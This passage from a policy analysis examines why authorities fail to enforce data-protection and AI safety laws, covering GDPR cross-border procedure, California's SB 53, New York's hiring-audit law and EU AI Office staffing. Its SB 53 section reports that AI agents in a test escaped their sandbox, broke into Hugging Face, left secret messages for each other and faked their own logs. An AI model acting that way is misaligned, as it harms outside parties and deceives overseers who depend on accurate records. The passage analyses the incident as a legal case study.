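The third difficulty is erasure. People can ask a company to delete their data, but a developer may be unable to remove one person's data from a trained model without training a new one. Regulators also disagree on when the duty applies. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a trained model contains no personal data. Five months later, the Board decided that a model may contain such data, unless the risk of anyone extracting it is negligible. A company facing an erasure order could cite one regulator's position against the other's.

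These are serious obstacles, but some authorities acted anyway. Since 2023 Italy's authority has temporarily restricted ChatGPT, ordered the companion chatbot Replika to suspend its service, and blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. An official interviewed by FRA said that after the decision on ChatGPT, other authorities formed a task force and opened preliminary investigations into OpenAI. In June 2024 Meta suspended plans to train its models on European users' posts because the Irish authority objected. Meta revived the plans soon after the Board's opinion, so the clarification changed what the company did, though in the company's favour.

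Legal uncertainty therefore makes acting riskier but doesn't prevent it. An authority can also act on grounds that avoid the unsettled question. Italy blocked DeepSeek for saying too little about how it collected and stored data, so no one had to decide whether a trained model contains personal data. These cases show that an authority was willing to act, but not that the courts would have upheld each measure.

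Sometimes authorities read the same provision differently, and it is hard to know whether the cause is doubt about the law or a preference for leniency. In 2018 Meta began to argue that its terms of service were a contract that entitled it to use people's data for personalised advertising. The Irish authority accepted this in a draft decision. Its counterparts in other countries objected, the Board overruled it, and the case ended in fines of €390 million, as Zhou (2025) recounts in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the lenient draft, because the Irish authority had already investigated. It may have sincerely believed that Meta was right. One case cannot show whether an authority prefers leniency, but if it always resolved disputed questions in companies' favour, that would suggest it does.

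### Companies that hold the evidence

When FRA asked about investigations, most interviewees said their main challenge was organisations' lack of cooperation. Some organisations sent poor information or sent it very late. If an organisation refuses outright, the authority may have to open separate proceedings about the refusal, which delays the original case. One interviewee said that some organisations let inspectors in only when a police officer comes with them. A shortage of money makes the problem worse, because authorities without technical staff have to rely on the information the company gives them.

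Lancieri (2022), in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap*, considers how market competition and private lawsuits, as well as regulators, might discipline companies. He reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and found none that reported a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. The review is good evidence that the enforcement gap is wide, though it appeared before the finding that European firms were storing less data. It is weaker evidence about causes, because studies of how companies treat personal data seldom show why regulators did not act against those companies.

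Lancieri's proposed remedies are more useful for diagnosis because each addresses a different cause of inaction. More resources for monitoring and enforcement, partly through litigation that pays for private watchdogs, would help an authority that is short of staff. Programmes that encourage whistleblowers would help one that cannot see inside companies, and greater public accountability would put pressure on one that is reluctant to act. None of these remedies would clarify an unclear provision.

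The strength of companies does not fully explain why authorities do not act either. Most consent banners broke the rules openly. Some of the richest firms, including Meta and TikTok, have received the largest fines in Europe, so a rich company can delay a penalty but cannot always prevent it.

The relative importance of these explanations will probably be different for frontier AI. An AI regulator that supervises a handful of large developers and receives few complaints would have little basis for saying that complaints left it no time to investigate. The information problem will be worse, because the public cannot see test results or internal models. Most of the data protection officials FRA interviewed felt unprepared to supervise new technologies such as AI and had almost no experience of such cases. Legal doubt will also matter wherever a statute leaves a word undefined, as SB 53 does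 with "extensive" internal use.

### A diagnostic procedure

A legislature or auditor can narrow down the causes in four steps.

1. **Pick a breach that is both visible and clearly unlawful.** A large developer that has published no safety framework would be an example. If the authority knows about it and does nothing, hidden evidence and unclear law cannot be the reason, which leaves resources and preference.

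2. **Check whether the authority uses its cheapest measures.** A warning letter costs very little. If the authority sends none, or spent its last budget increase mainly on guidance, it is probably reluctant, and more money will buy more guidance. If its staff have a long backlog and no time for new cases, it is probably overloaded. Telling an overloaded authority to be tougher will fail, as it did for the authorities in Sivan-Sevilla's study whose strict strategies stayed on paper. It may also push the authority towards small, easy cases.

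3. **If it acts only on visible breaches, find out where the other investigations stop.** Files that wait for months on a company's answers point to an information problem. The authority then needs rights of access and a quick penalty for obstruction, along with experts who can interpret what it obtains. Rewriting the duty in clearer words will not help if nobody can see whether the company fulfilled it.

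4. **Look for complete files that the authority never takes to a decision.** If these concern the same disputed provision, its lawyers probably fear losing. New guidance, an amendment or a test case could resolve the doubt, while extra investigators would only add to the pile. If the abandoned files concern settled law, the problem is more likely to be reluctance or pressure from outside.

The procedure needs repeating after each reform, because removing one obstacle often exposes another. For example, an authority that obtains a company's test records may then discover that none of its staff can interpret them.

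## Writing a duty whose breach can be proved

The wording a legislature chooses for a duty largely determines how enforceable the law is, because it sets which facts an authority must later prove to show a breach. Lawyers call these facts the elements of the breach. An authority that fails to prove one element loses the case, however good its evidence on the rest. A duty to file a report by a given date has few elements, while a duty to take "appropriate" care of something has elements that honest experts could dispute for years.

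### Rules, principles and self-written plans

Suppose a legislature wants frontier developers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could write a precise rule requiring developers to run a named test before release and file the results with the regulator. It could write a broad principle that developers must make their models safe. Or it could require each large developer to write its own plan and follow it, as California did in SB 53.

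To enforce the rule, the authority needs to prove little more than the release date and that nothing had been filed. Enforcing the principle is harder because the authority has to establish how safe the model should have been and then show that it fell short, mostly from technical evidence that the company holds. A plan the company wrote itself falls between the two in difficulty, depending largely on how clearly it is written.

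| | Precise rule | Broad principle | Duty to follow one's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must prove | A specified act did not happen by a specified time | Conduct fell below a standard that the court has to work out | What the plan means, that its conditions arose, and that the company departed from it |
| How companies evade it | Stay just below the threshold, or run the test badly | Argue that their existing practice is reasonable | Promise little, or rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient |
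| How it ages | Quickly, if it names a number or a technique | Slowly | As the company chooses |

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules and principles for regulating frontier AI. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which conduct would serve its aim, but they cost more to enforce. One law can use both, with precise reporting deadlines and a general duty to maintain safeguards.

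For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply and governments urgently build expertise. They say the law should then probably become more rule-based over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

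An official may see at once from a test report that the testing was inadequate, but convincing a judge is harder, because the company will bring its own experts. Principles therefore suit an authority that can order changes itself, like the EU's AI Office, better than one that has to sue, like California's Attorney General. California also adopted flexible principles without much of the oversight that this approach calls for. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

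Supporters describe the result as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) dismisses the law as mere "disclosure of intentions". That is a little unfair, since a large developer that departs from its framework faces a penalty. But the penalty protects the public only to the extent that the framework makes definite commitments.

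### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. About 700 agents, programs that pursue a goal without supervision, took part. Nobody had told them to attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

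SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of incident. On 10 August a legislator asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, whether it had received any reports. He replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which part of the definition the event failed to meet.

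| Kind of incident | Statutory definition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
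| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
| Deception | The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

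The first three kinds clearly do not apply. Yet the agents did much of what the legislature feared. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight" and a model that evades its developer's control, and the only element missing from the incident was harm on the required scale.

The fourth kind is more doubtful. Mission Local reported that agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks like deceiving the developer, but SB 53 excludes some incidents that happen during evaluations. It does so only if the incident involves deception that the developer designed the evaluation to bring out, though Mission Local and KQED both describe the exclusion without these limits. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion does not apply.

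The state would still have to prove that the model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, a figure that OpenAI knows and outsiders can only estimate. It would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The definition has at least five elements: a frontier model, deception, the subversion of controls, the absence of a qualifying evaluation, and the added risk. If the state had, say, an 80% chance of proving each element after proving the earlier ones, its chance of proving all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

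If Snow was right, the reporting duty did not cover the break-in. If the fourth definition applied, OpenAI broke its duty to report and the state did not enforce it. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, because nobody has published an element-by-element analysis of the definition.

California's legislature chose this narrow wording. Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents, but legislators responded to opposition by limiting some categories to events that cause harm, according to the committee's analysis. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One argument for a high threshold is that an emergency office does not need a report of every software fault. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But if the duty begins only when somebody is hurt, the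 state will learn about most dangerous models too late.

Even the 15-day limit is imprecise, because it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If the incident had been reportable, the company and the state could have argued over whether this detection counted as discovery. A deadline is easier to enforce if it runs from an event with a date, such as the first internal alert or the first message from the victim.

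OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would improve the law because the state would not have to wait for injuries or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the word "could" leaves room for dispute about what a model was capable of, and the reference to confidential information might leave out an intrusion that damages a system without exposing secrets. For example, the proposal might not cover an earlier incident, mentioned by Mission Local, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

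A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model entered a computer system without the system owner's permission. The authority could prove the entry from access logs and the owner's testimony. The duty would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the three intrusions that Anthropic found after reviewing about 141,000 of its own test records. Some reports would be trivial, but there are so few developers that an office could probably read them all.

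OpenAI could still face other legal consequences despite the narrow definition. Mission Local reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the break-in. SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, it may have violated the statute even though it had nothing to report.

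### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under that part of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

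According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, later alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

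OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

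What the Attorney General would have to prove depends on which reading the court accepted. Under the Midas Project's reading, the state would need to show only that the model was in the high category, which Altman had announced, and that the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure, so it relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This suggests that the newer model has long-range autonomy, but it would probably not settle the matter in court. Whether OpenAI breached its duty would then depend on a condition that neither side can measure properly, and OpenAI both wrote the document that sets the condition and holds the evidence.

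The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's reading is quite possibly correct, but the company published it with the release, when it had an obvious interest in the answer.

SB 53 makes this kind of dispute likely. A company that promises a specific safeguard can be penalised for omitting it, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is fairly safe, so companies have a reason to choose vaguer wording when they revise their frameworks. The statute allows a developer to weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all already weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to an assessment by the non-profit Future of Life Institute cited by KQED.

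Another clause bans false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An ambiguous framework makes that defence easier. The clause that penalises departures from the framework has no such exemption, so it gives the state a better basis for a case like this one.

One clear advantage of self-written duties is that outsiders can spot possible breaches. The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's records, yet it identified one within days by comparing two published documents. If the only duty had been that models must be safe, the group would have had nothing to compare.

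### Compliance on paper

A company can also follow its plan exactly without becoming much safer. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how this happened when American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices and written policies, which demonstrated good intentions but left managers considerable freedom over whom they hired and promoted. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Through this symbolic compliance, the companies' own procedures influenced what the law meant.

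Ari Waldman, a law professor, made a similar argument about privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies turned broad duties into checklists, impact assessments and records, often with software from vendors that sold compliance as a product. This gave companies a file to show a regulator, but their engineers could design products much as before. Waldman relied largely on interviews, so the work cannot establish how common this is. The account is also incomplete, because European firms did store less data after the GDPR.

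AI companies show some of the same pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies, on topics including fairness, privacy and safety. Awareness had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lacked the training and organisational support to use them, and the tools fitted poorly with their daily tasks. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to value substantive accountability above procedural compliance.

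The review is better evidence about offices and toolkits than about whether products became safer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the findings depend heavily on what employees told researchers. The review's search ended in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and most of the studies are not about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may have more reason than an ordinary software company to take its own tests seriously.

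Drafting can make symbolic compliance harder. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors. A developer could presumably meet that duty by explaining that it seldom uses them. A stricter statute could tie the framework to the release decision by requiring the developer to record a test result before release, name the person who approved the release, and delay it if the result crossed a stated limit. The authority could then check whether the test came before the release and whether the result was within the limit, instead of judging the quality of a description.

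### When companies decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, seems precise. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Anyone can check whether an employer has posted the audit results online.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers. They found audits for 18 of them and notices to applicants for 13. The 95% without a discoverable audit did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. Roughly, the tool's score must be the sole criterion, outweigh every other one, or overrule a human conclusion. An employer can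 decide that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than that, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot distinguish this employer from one that is breaking the law or one that uses no such tool.

The few published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected the less favoured group more than 80% as often as the more favoured one. The 80% threshold is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

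The city's own checks did not resolve the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which suggests that the department had not looked very hard. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, unsurprisingly, since an applicant can hardly know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. Bad drafting and weak enforcement made each other worse, because the discretion in the law gave officials an easy explanation for every missing audit.

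The city could remedy this by requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement that it uses no automated screening tool, or that it uses one that falls outside the law for stated reasons. Failing to file would be a breach that anyone could prove, and if a statement was false, investigators would have a specific claim to test. The internal records of data breaches that the GDPR requires serve a similar purpose.

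SB 53 needs this more than Local Law 144 does, because developers are the first to judge whether an event is a critical safety incident. The law could require a developer that decides an event isn't reportable to explain why in writing, element by element, and send the explanation to the Office of Emergency Services. Under that rule, the state would have had OpenAI's reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in and could have accepted or rejected it.

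### Keeping precise rules up to date

Precise rules become obsolete, and in AI this may happen before a legislature finishes debating them. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that two years earlier the company's model had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests. By April 2026, one of its models had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 2024 statute that named a particular hacking test would have been useless by then. Thresholds become obsolete too. One of the models in Anthropic's accidental intrusions was not a frontier model, so a law that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power would not have covered it.

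One reply is to keep the numbers and test methods out of the statute. The legislature imposes a lasting duty to meet minimum standards, and a regulator revises the standards on a fixed date each year. The fixed date matters because a regulator that can choose when to revise its rules can postpone the work indefinitely. Standards revised annually would still lag behind the technology, but even an outdated minimum would catch a developer that had done no testing. If the minimum were added to the developer's own plan, the plan could cover newer dangers between revisions. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for mandatory safety standards in a national law.

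SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but not of "critical safety incident", the term that kept the Hugging Face break-in off the state's records. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to enact. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but regulations cannot replace a definition in the statute.

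Annual standards need a regulator with enough technical staff to write them, and developers will lobby for weak ones. A duty to resolve ambiguity before release would demand less of the regulator. The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI's framework was unclear, the company should have clarified it before releasing the model. A statute could require a developer that found a relevant passage of its framework unclear to publish its interpretation, say, 14 days before release. If the developer failed to, the court would adopt the strictest reasonable reading. Courts often similarly read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it.

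Under such a rule, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been much simpler. OpenAI's interpretation appeared with the release, so it would have come too late, and the state could have relied on the Midas Project's reading if the court found it reasonable. The rule would not go out of date, because it does not mention any technology. A developer could still publish a lenient interpretation in time, and many would, so the duty works best with minimum standards that limit how lenient an interpretation can be.

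## Choosing and staffing the authority

Even when violations are easy to prove, a duty goes unenforced unless an authority takes up the case. When legislators choose that authority, they also determine who can put pressure on it and whether anyone else can act if it doesn't. The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities and makes one of them responsible for supervising each multinational company. The EU instead chose a central supervisor for general-purpose AI models, while California and New York rely on state officials.

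### How the one-stop-shop works

In a cross-border case, the lead authority is the one in the EU country where the company has its main establishment. This is normally the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it. Italy could therefore restrict ChatGPT in 2023 and block DeepSeek in 2025 without waiting for Ireland.

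The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those that received complaints or whose residents are substantially affected. They have four weeks to object. An objection must dispute the proposed measures or the finding on whether the company broke the law, and it must explain how the draft would endanger people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.

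If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where each country has one vote. The Board has a month, or two in a complex case, to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that complies with the Board's ruling.

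All of this happens after the lead authority has written a draft. The other authorities can make a lenient draft harsher, but if the lead authority never produces one, they have nothing to object to. The main exception is an emergency power that lets an authority impose measures in its own country for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising. In October, the Board told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

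### How the Board raised WhatsApp's fine

On 10 December 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The DPC sent its draft decision to the other data protection authorities two years later, in December 2020, according to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021). Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021) reports that the draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

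Eight authorities objected. The DPC could not agree with them and referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. On 28 July the Board instructed the DPC to increase the fine. Reuters (2021) reported that the Board wanted the calculation to take account of the turnover of Facebook, WhatsApp's parent company, and gave WhatsApp three months to comply instead of six. The DPC's final decision of 20 August imposed a fine of €225 million, at least 4.5 times the amount in its draft.

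The DPC had still done most of the work behind the final decision. According to The Journal (2021), the other authorities left the vast majority of its findings uncontested. Much of the disagreement was about how to calculate the fine, including whose turnover to count, a legal question that an authority could get wrong in good faith.

The dispute procedure also caused little of the delay. The inquiry lasted 32 months, of which the DPC spent 24 producing its draft decision and the Board spent less than two on the dispute. When the fine was announced, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, told Reuters that Ireland now needed to decide its "many other open cases on WhatsApp". The Board could not act on those cases until the DPC had drafted decisions.

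Giving the Board the final say created a second decision for the company to challenge. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022, ruling that the company could contest only the Irish decision, in an Irish court. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) on 10 February and sent the case back. By then, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the EU's courts had still not considered whether the Board was right.

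### Whether host countries go easy on large companies

Critics of the one-stop-shop argue that it gives the most important cases to the countries with the most to lose from them. Ten corporate groups have paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax in recent years, and American technology companies are among the largest payers. If one of these companies moved its jobs elsewhere, Ireland would bear most of the cost. Stricter enforcement benefits people across the EU, but only a little more than 1% of them live in Ireland. A government that considered only its own residents would therefore want less enforcement than Europeans as a whole would want.

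The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2023 that the Board had overruled three quarters of the DPC's decisions in major EU cases, each time demanding tougher action. Giulia Gentile and Orla Lynskey argue in *Deficient by Design?* (2022) that the GDPR's cross-border procedure is itself at fault, partly because it leaves so much to differing national rules. If they are right, replacing the Irish authority's leadership would not solve the problem.

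The DPC rejects the accusation. It says its inquiries raise new and complex questions, that it must give companies a fair hearing or lose in court, and that its critics overlook the complaints it settles without a formal decision. It can also point to its fines, the largest in Europe. No other authority objected to its draft decision before it fined TikTok €530 million in 2025.

The incentive is real, but its effect on the DPC is harder to establish. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent, so a government that wanted leniency would have to seek it indirectly, through budgets and appointments. The Irish government also has a reason to want large fines, because the money goes to the state. Luxembourg, which is much smaller than Ireland and hosts Amazon's European headquarters, still imposed the €746 million fine that a court later set aside. The three-quarters figure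 rests on a few early decisions, made while all the authorities were still working out how to set fines.

In 2025 the Irish government chose a former Meta lobbyist as one of the Data Protection Commission's three commissioners, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission. A commissioner who has worked for a large platform has useful knowledge of how it makes decisions, but complainants have reason to doubt that commissioner's neutrality in cases about the platform. AI regulators will face this problem more often, because so few companies train frontier models.

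### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has reformed the procedure without changing which authority leads. Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, sets common conditions for accepting complaints and gives both sides clearer rights to be heard. The lead authority will have to send the others a summary of the key issues early in the case, so that they can disagree before it has spent two years on a draft. It will normally have 15 months to produce the draft, which can be extended by 12 months in complex cases. Simple cases will follow a shorter, 12-month procedure.

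The early summary will probably help more than the deadlines in the largest cases. The draft in the WhatsApp case took 24 months, already within the extended limit of 27. The deadlines should help more with cases that an authority would otherwise leave untouched for years. They do not change the host country's incentives, and a lenient authority could still write a lenient draft on time.

### One supervisor for general-purpose models

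Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises all developers of general-purpose models, so a developer cannot get a friendlier supervisor by moving its headquarters from Paris to Dublin. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. Central supervision also lets the EU concentrate scarce experts in one place instead of asking 27 countries to find their own.

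The central team is small, though. In May 2024 the Commission planned an office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By July 2026 it had 145, a Commission official told Soares, but many of them do other work. The AI safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety unit at 36, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary reply that put it at over 40.

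Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Those two units had about 72 people in July, so they would have to more than double to reach 160 and nearly triple to reach 200. No authority has supervised developers of such models long enough to show which figure is closer to what is needed. The data protection record gives reason to doubt that extra staff alone would produce more enforcement, but a unit of 38 cannot evaluate many advanced models in depth at once.

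The Commission plans to recruit about 40 more people for the two units during 2027, but the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says the recruitment depends on the budget and may be postponed or cancelled. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described a similar group of 38 as if the expansion were already under way. Even if the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 112 people, and their work is growing because amendments to the AI Act have given the Office authority over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

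National authorities still enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems, and many countries were slow to prepare. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up a single contact point for market supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026. A country that was late to notify may still have had a working authority. But if the EU had copied the one-stop-shop for frontier developers, a company's supervision might have depended on a country that had not finished setting up its system. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

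### Pay, contracts and nationality

The AI Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed in December 2024. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

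Applicants for the new posts must be EU citizens with a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Contracts last one year at first and six years at most, so staff could investigate a company and leave before the courts had finished with the case. The WhatsApp case has already lasted more than six years since the inquiry opened in December 2018. Staff who reach the six-year limit must also leave just when they know the companies well, and some will presumably go to work for those companies.

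Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows that a public employer can do better. It pays more than normal civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer also reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the Office for the institute in 2025. But the institute has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research. A regulator also needs lawyers and investigators, and two of the four job profiles in the Commission's recruitment call are legal.

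The Office could reduce its disadvantage without matching company salaries. Permanent contracts for a core of technical staff would help the Office retain what they learn, and faster hiring would cost little. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office and the national authorities, and the Office may appoint panel members to evaluate a model. But part-time experts are less suited to daily supervision, and many are likely to have ties to a developer because the field has so few specialists.

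### California and New York

California has its Attorney General enforce SB 53 instead of a specialised AI regulator. The Attorney General's office also handles crime, consumer fraud and environmental cases. Two other state agencies handle incident reports and review the law's definitions. New York's new office will be closer to the European model because it will supervise large developers continuously.

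| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises developers | AI Office | No single body | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who pursues a penalty | European Commission, which can fine directly | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts |
| Who chooses the people in charge | European Commission | Voters elect the Attorney General | The governor nominates the department's head; voters elect the Attorney General |
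| Who pays for supervision | EU budget | State budget | Large developers |

California's lawyers are experienced litigators, and they can hire experts for individual cases. But the state lacks a team that follows the same few developers from one model to the next and would notice if one of them dropped a safety test. New York's office could build that knowledge, but it would have to pass it on to lawyers in a different agency. If the two agencies disagreed about a case, the office could not seek the penalty itself.

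The argument about host countries applies to California too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, and the state depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. Its elected Attorney General does not take orders from the governor and may gain votes by suing an unpopular company, but also needs donors and may want higher office. New York has less to lose if a Californian developer is unhappy. It also enforces its own law, so unlike the national authorities under the GDPR, it does not have to wait for another state to lead.

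### Political and trade pressure

Moving enforcement to Brussels reduces the influence of local jobs and tax revenue, but exposes it to international politics. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade relations and promotes European industry. The Office itself must encourage AI innovation as well as enforce AI rules. It lacks the legal independence that the GDPR gives data protection authorities.

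The pressure is already visible. The Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. US President Donald Trump responded that the EU was "robbing" American firms and threatened it with "a very big price", Soares reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

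The Commission did announce the Google fine, so the threats have not stopped it from acting. It can probably resist a foreign government better than Ireland could alone, because it speaks for a market of about 450 million people. But a government that wants leniency for an AI developer has to persuade only one institution. American states face pressure from their own federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

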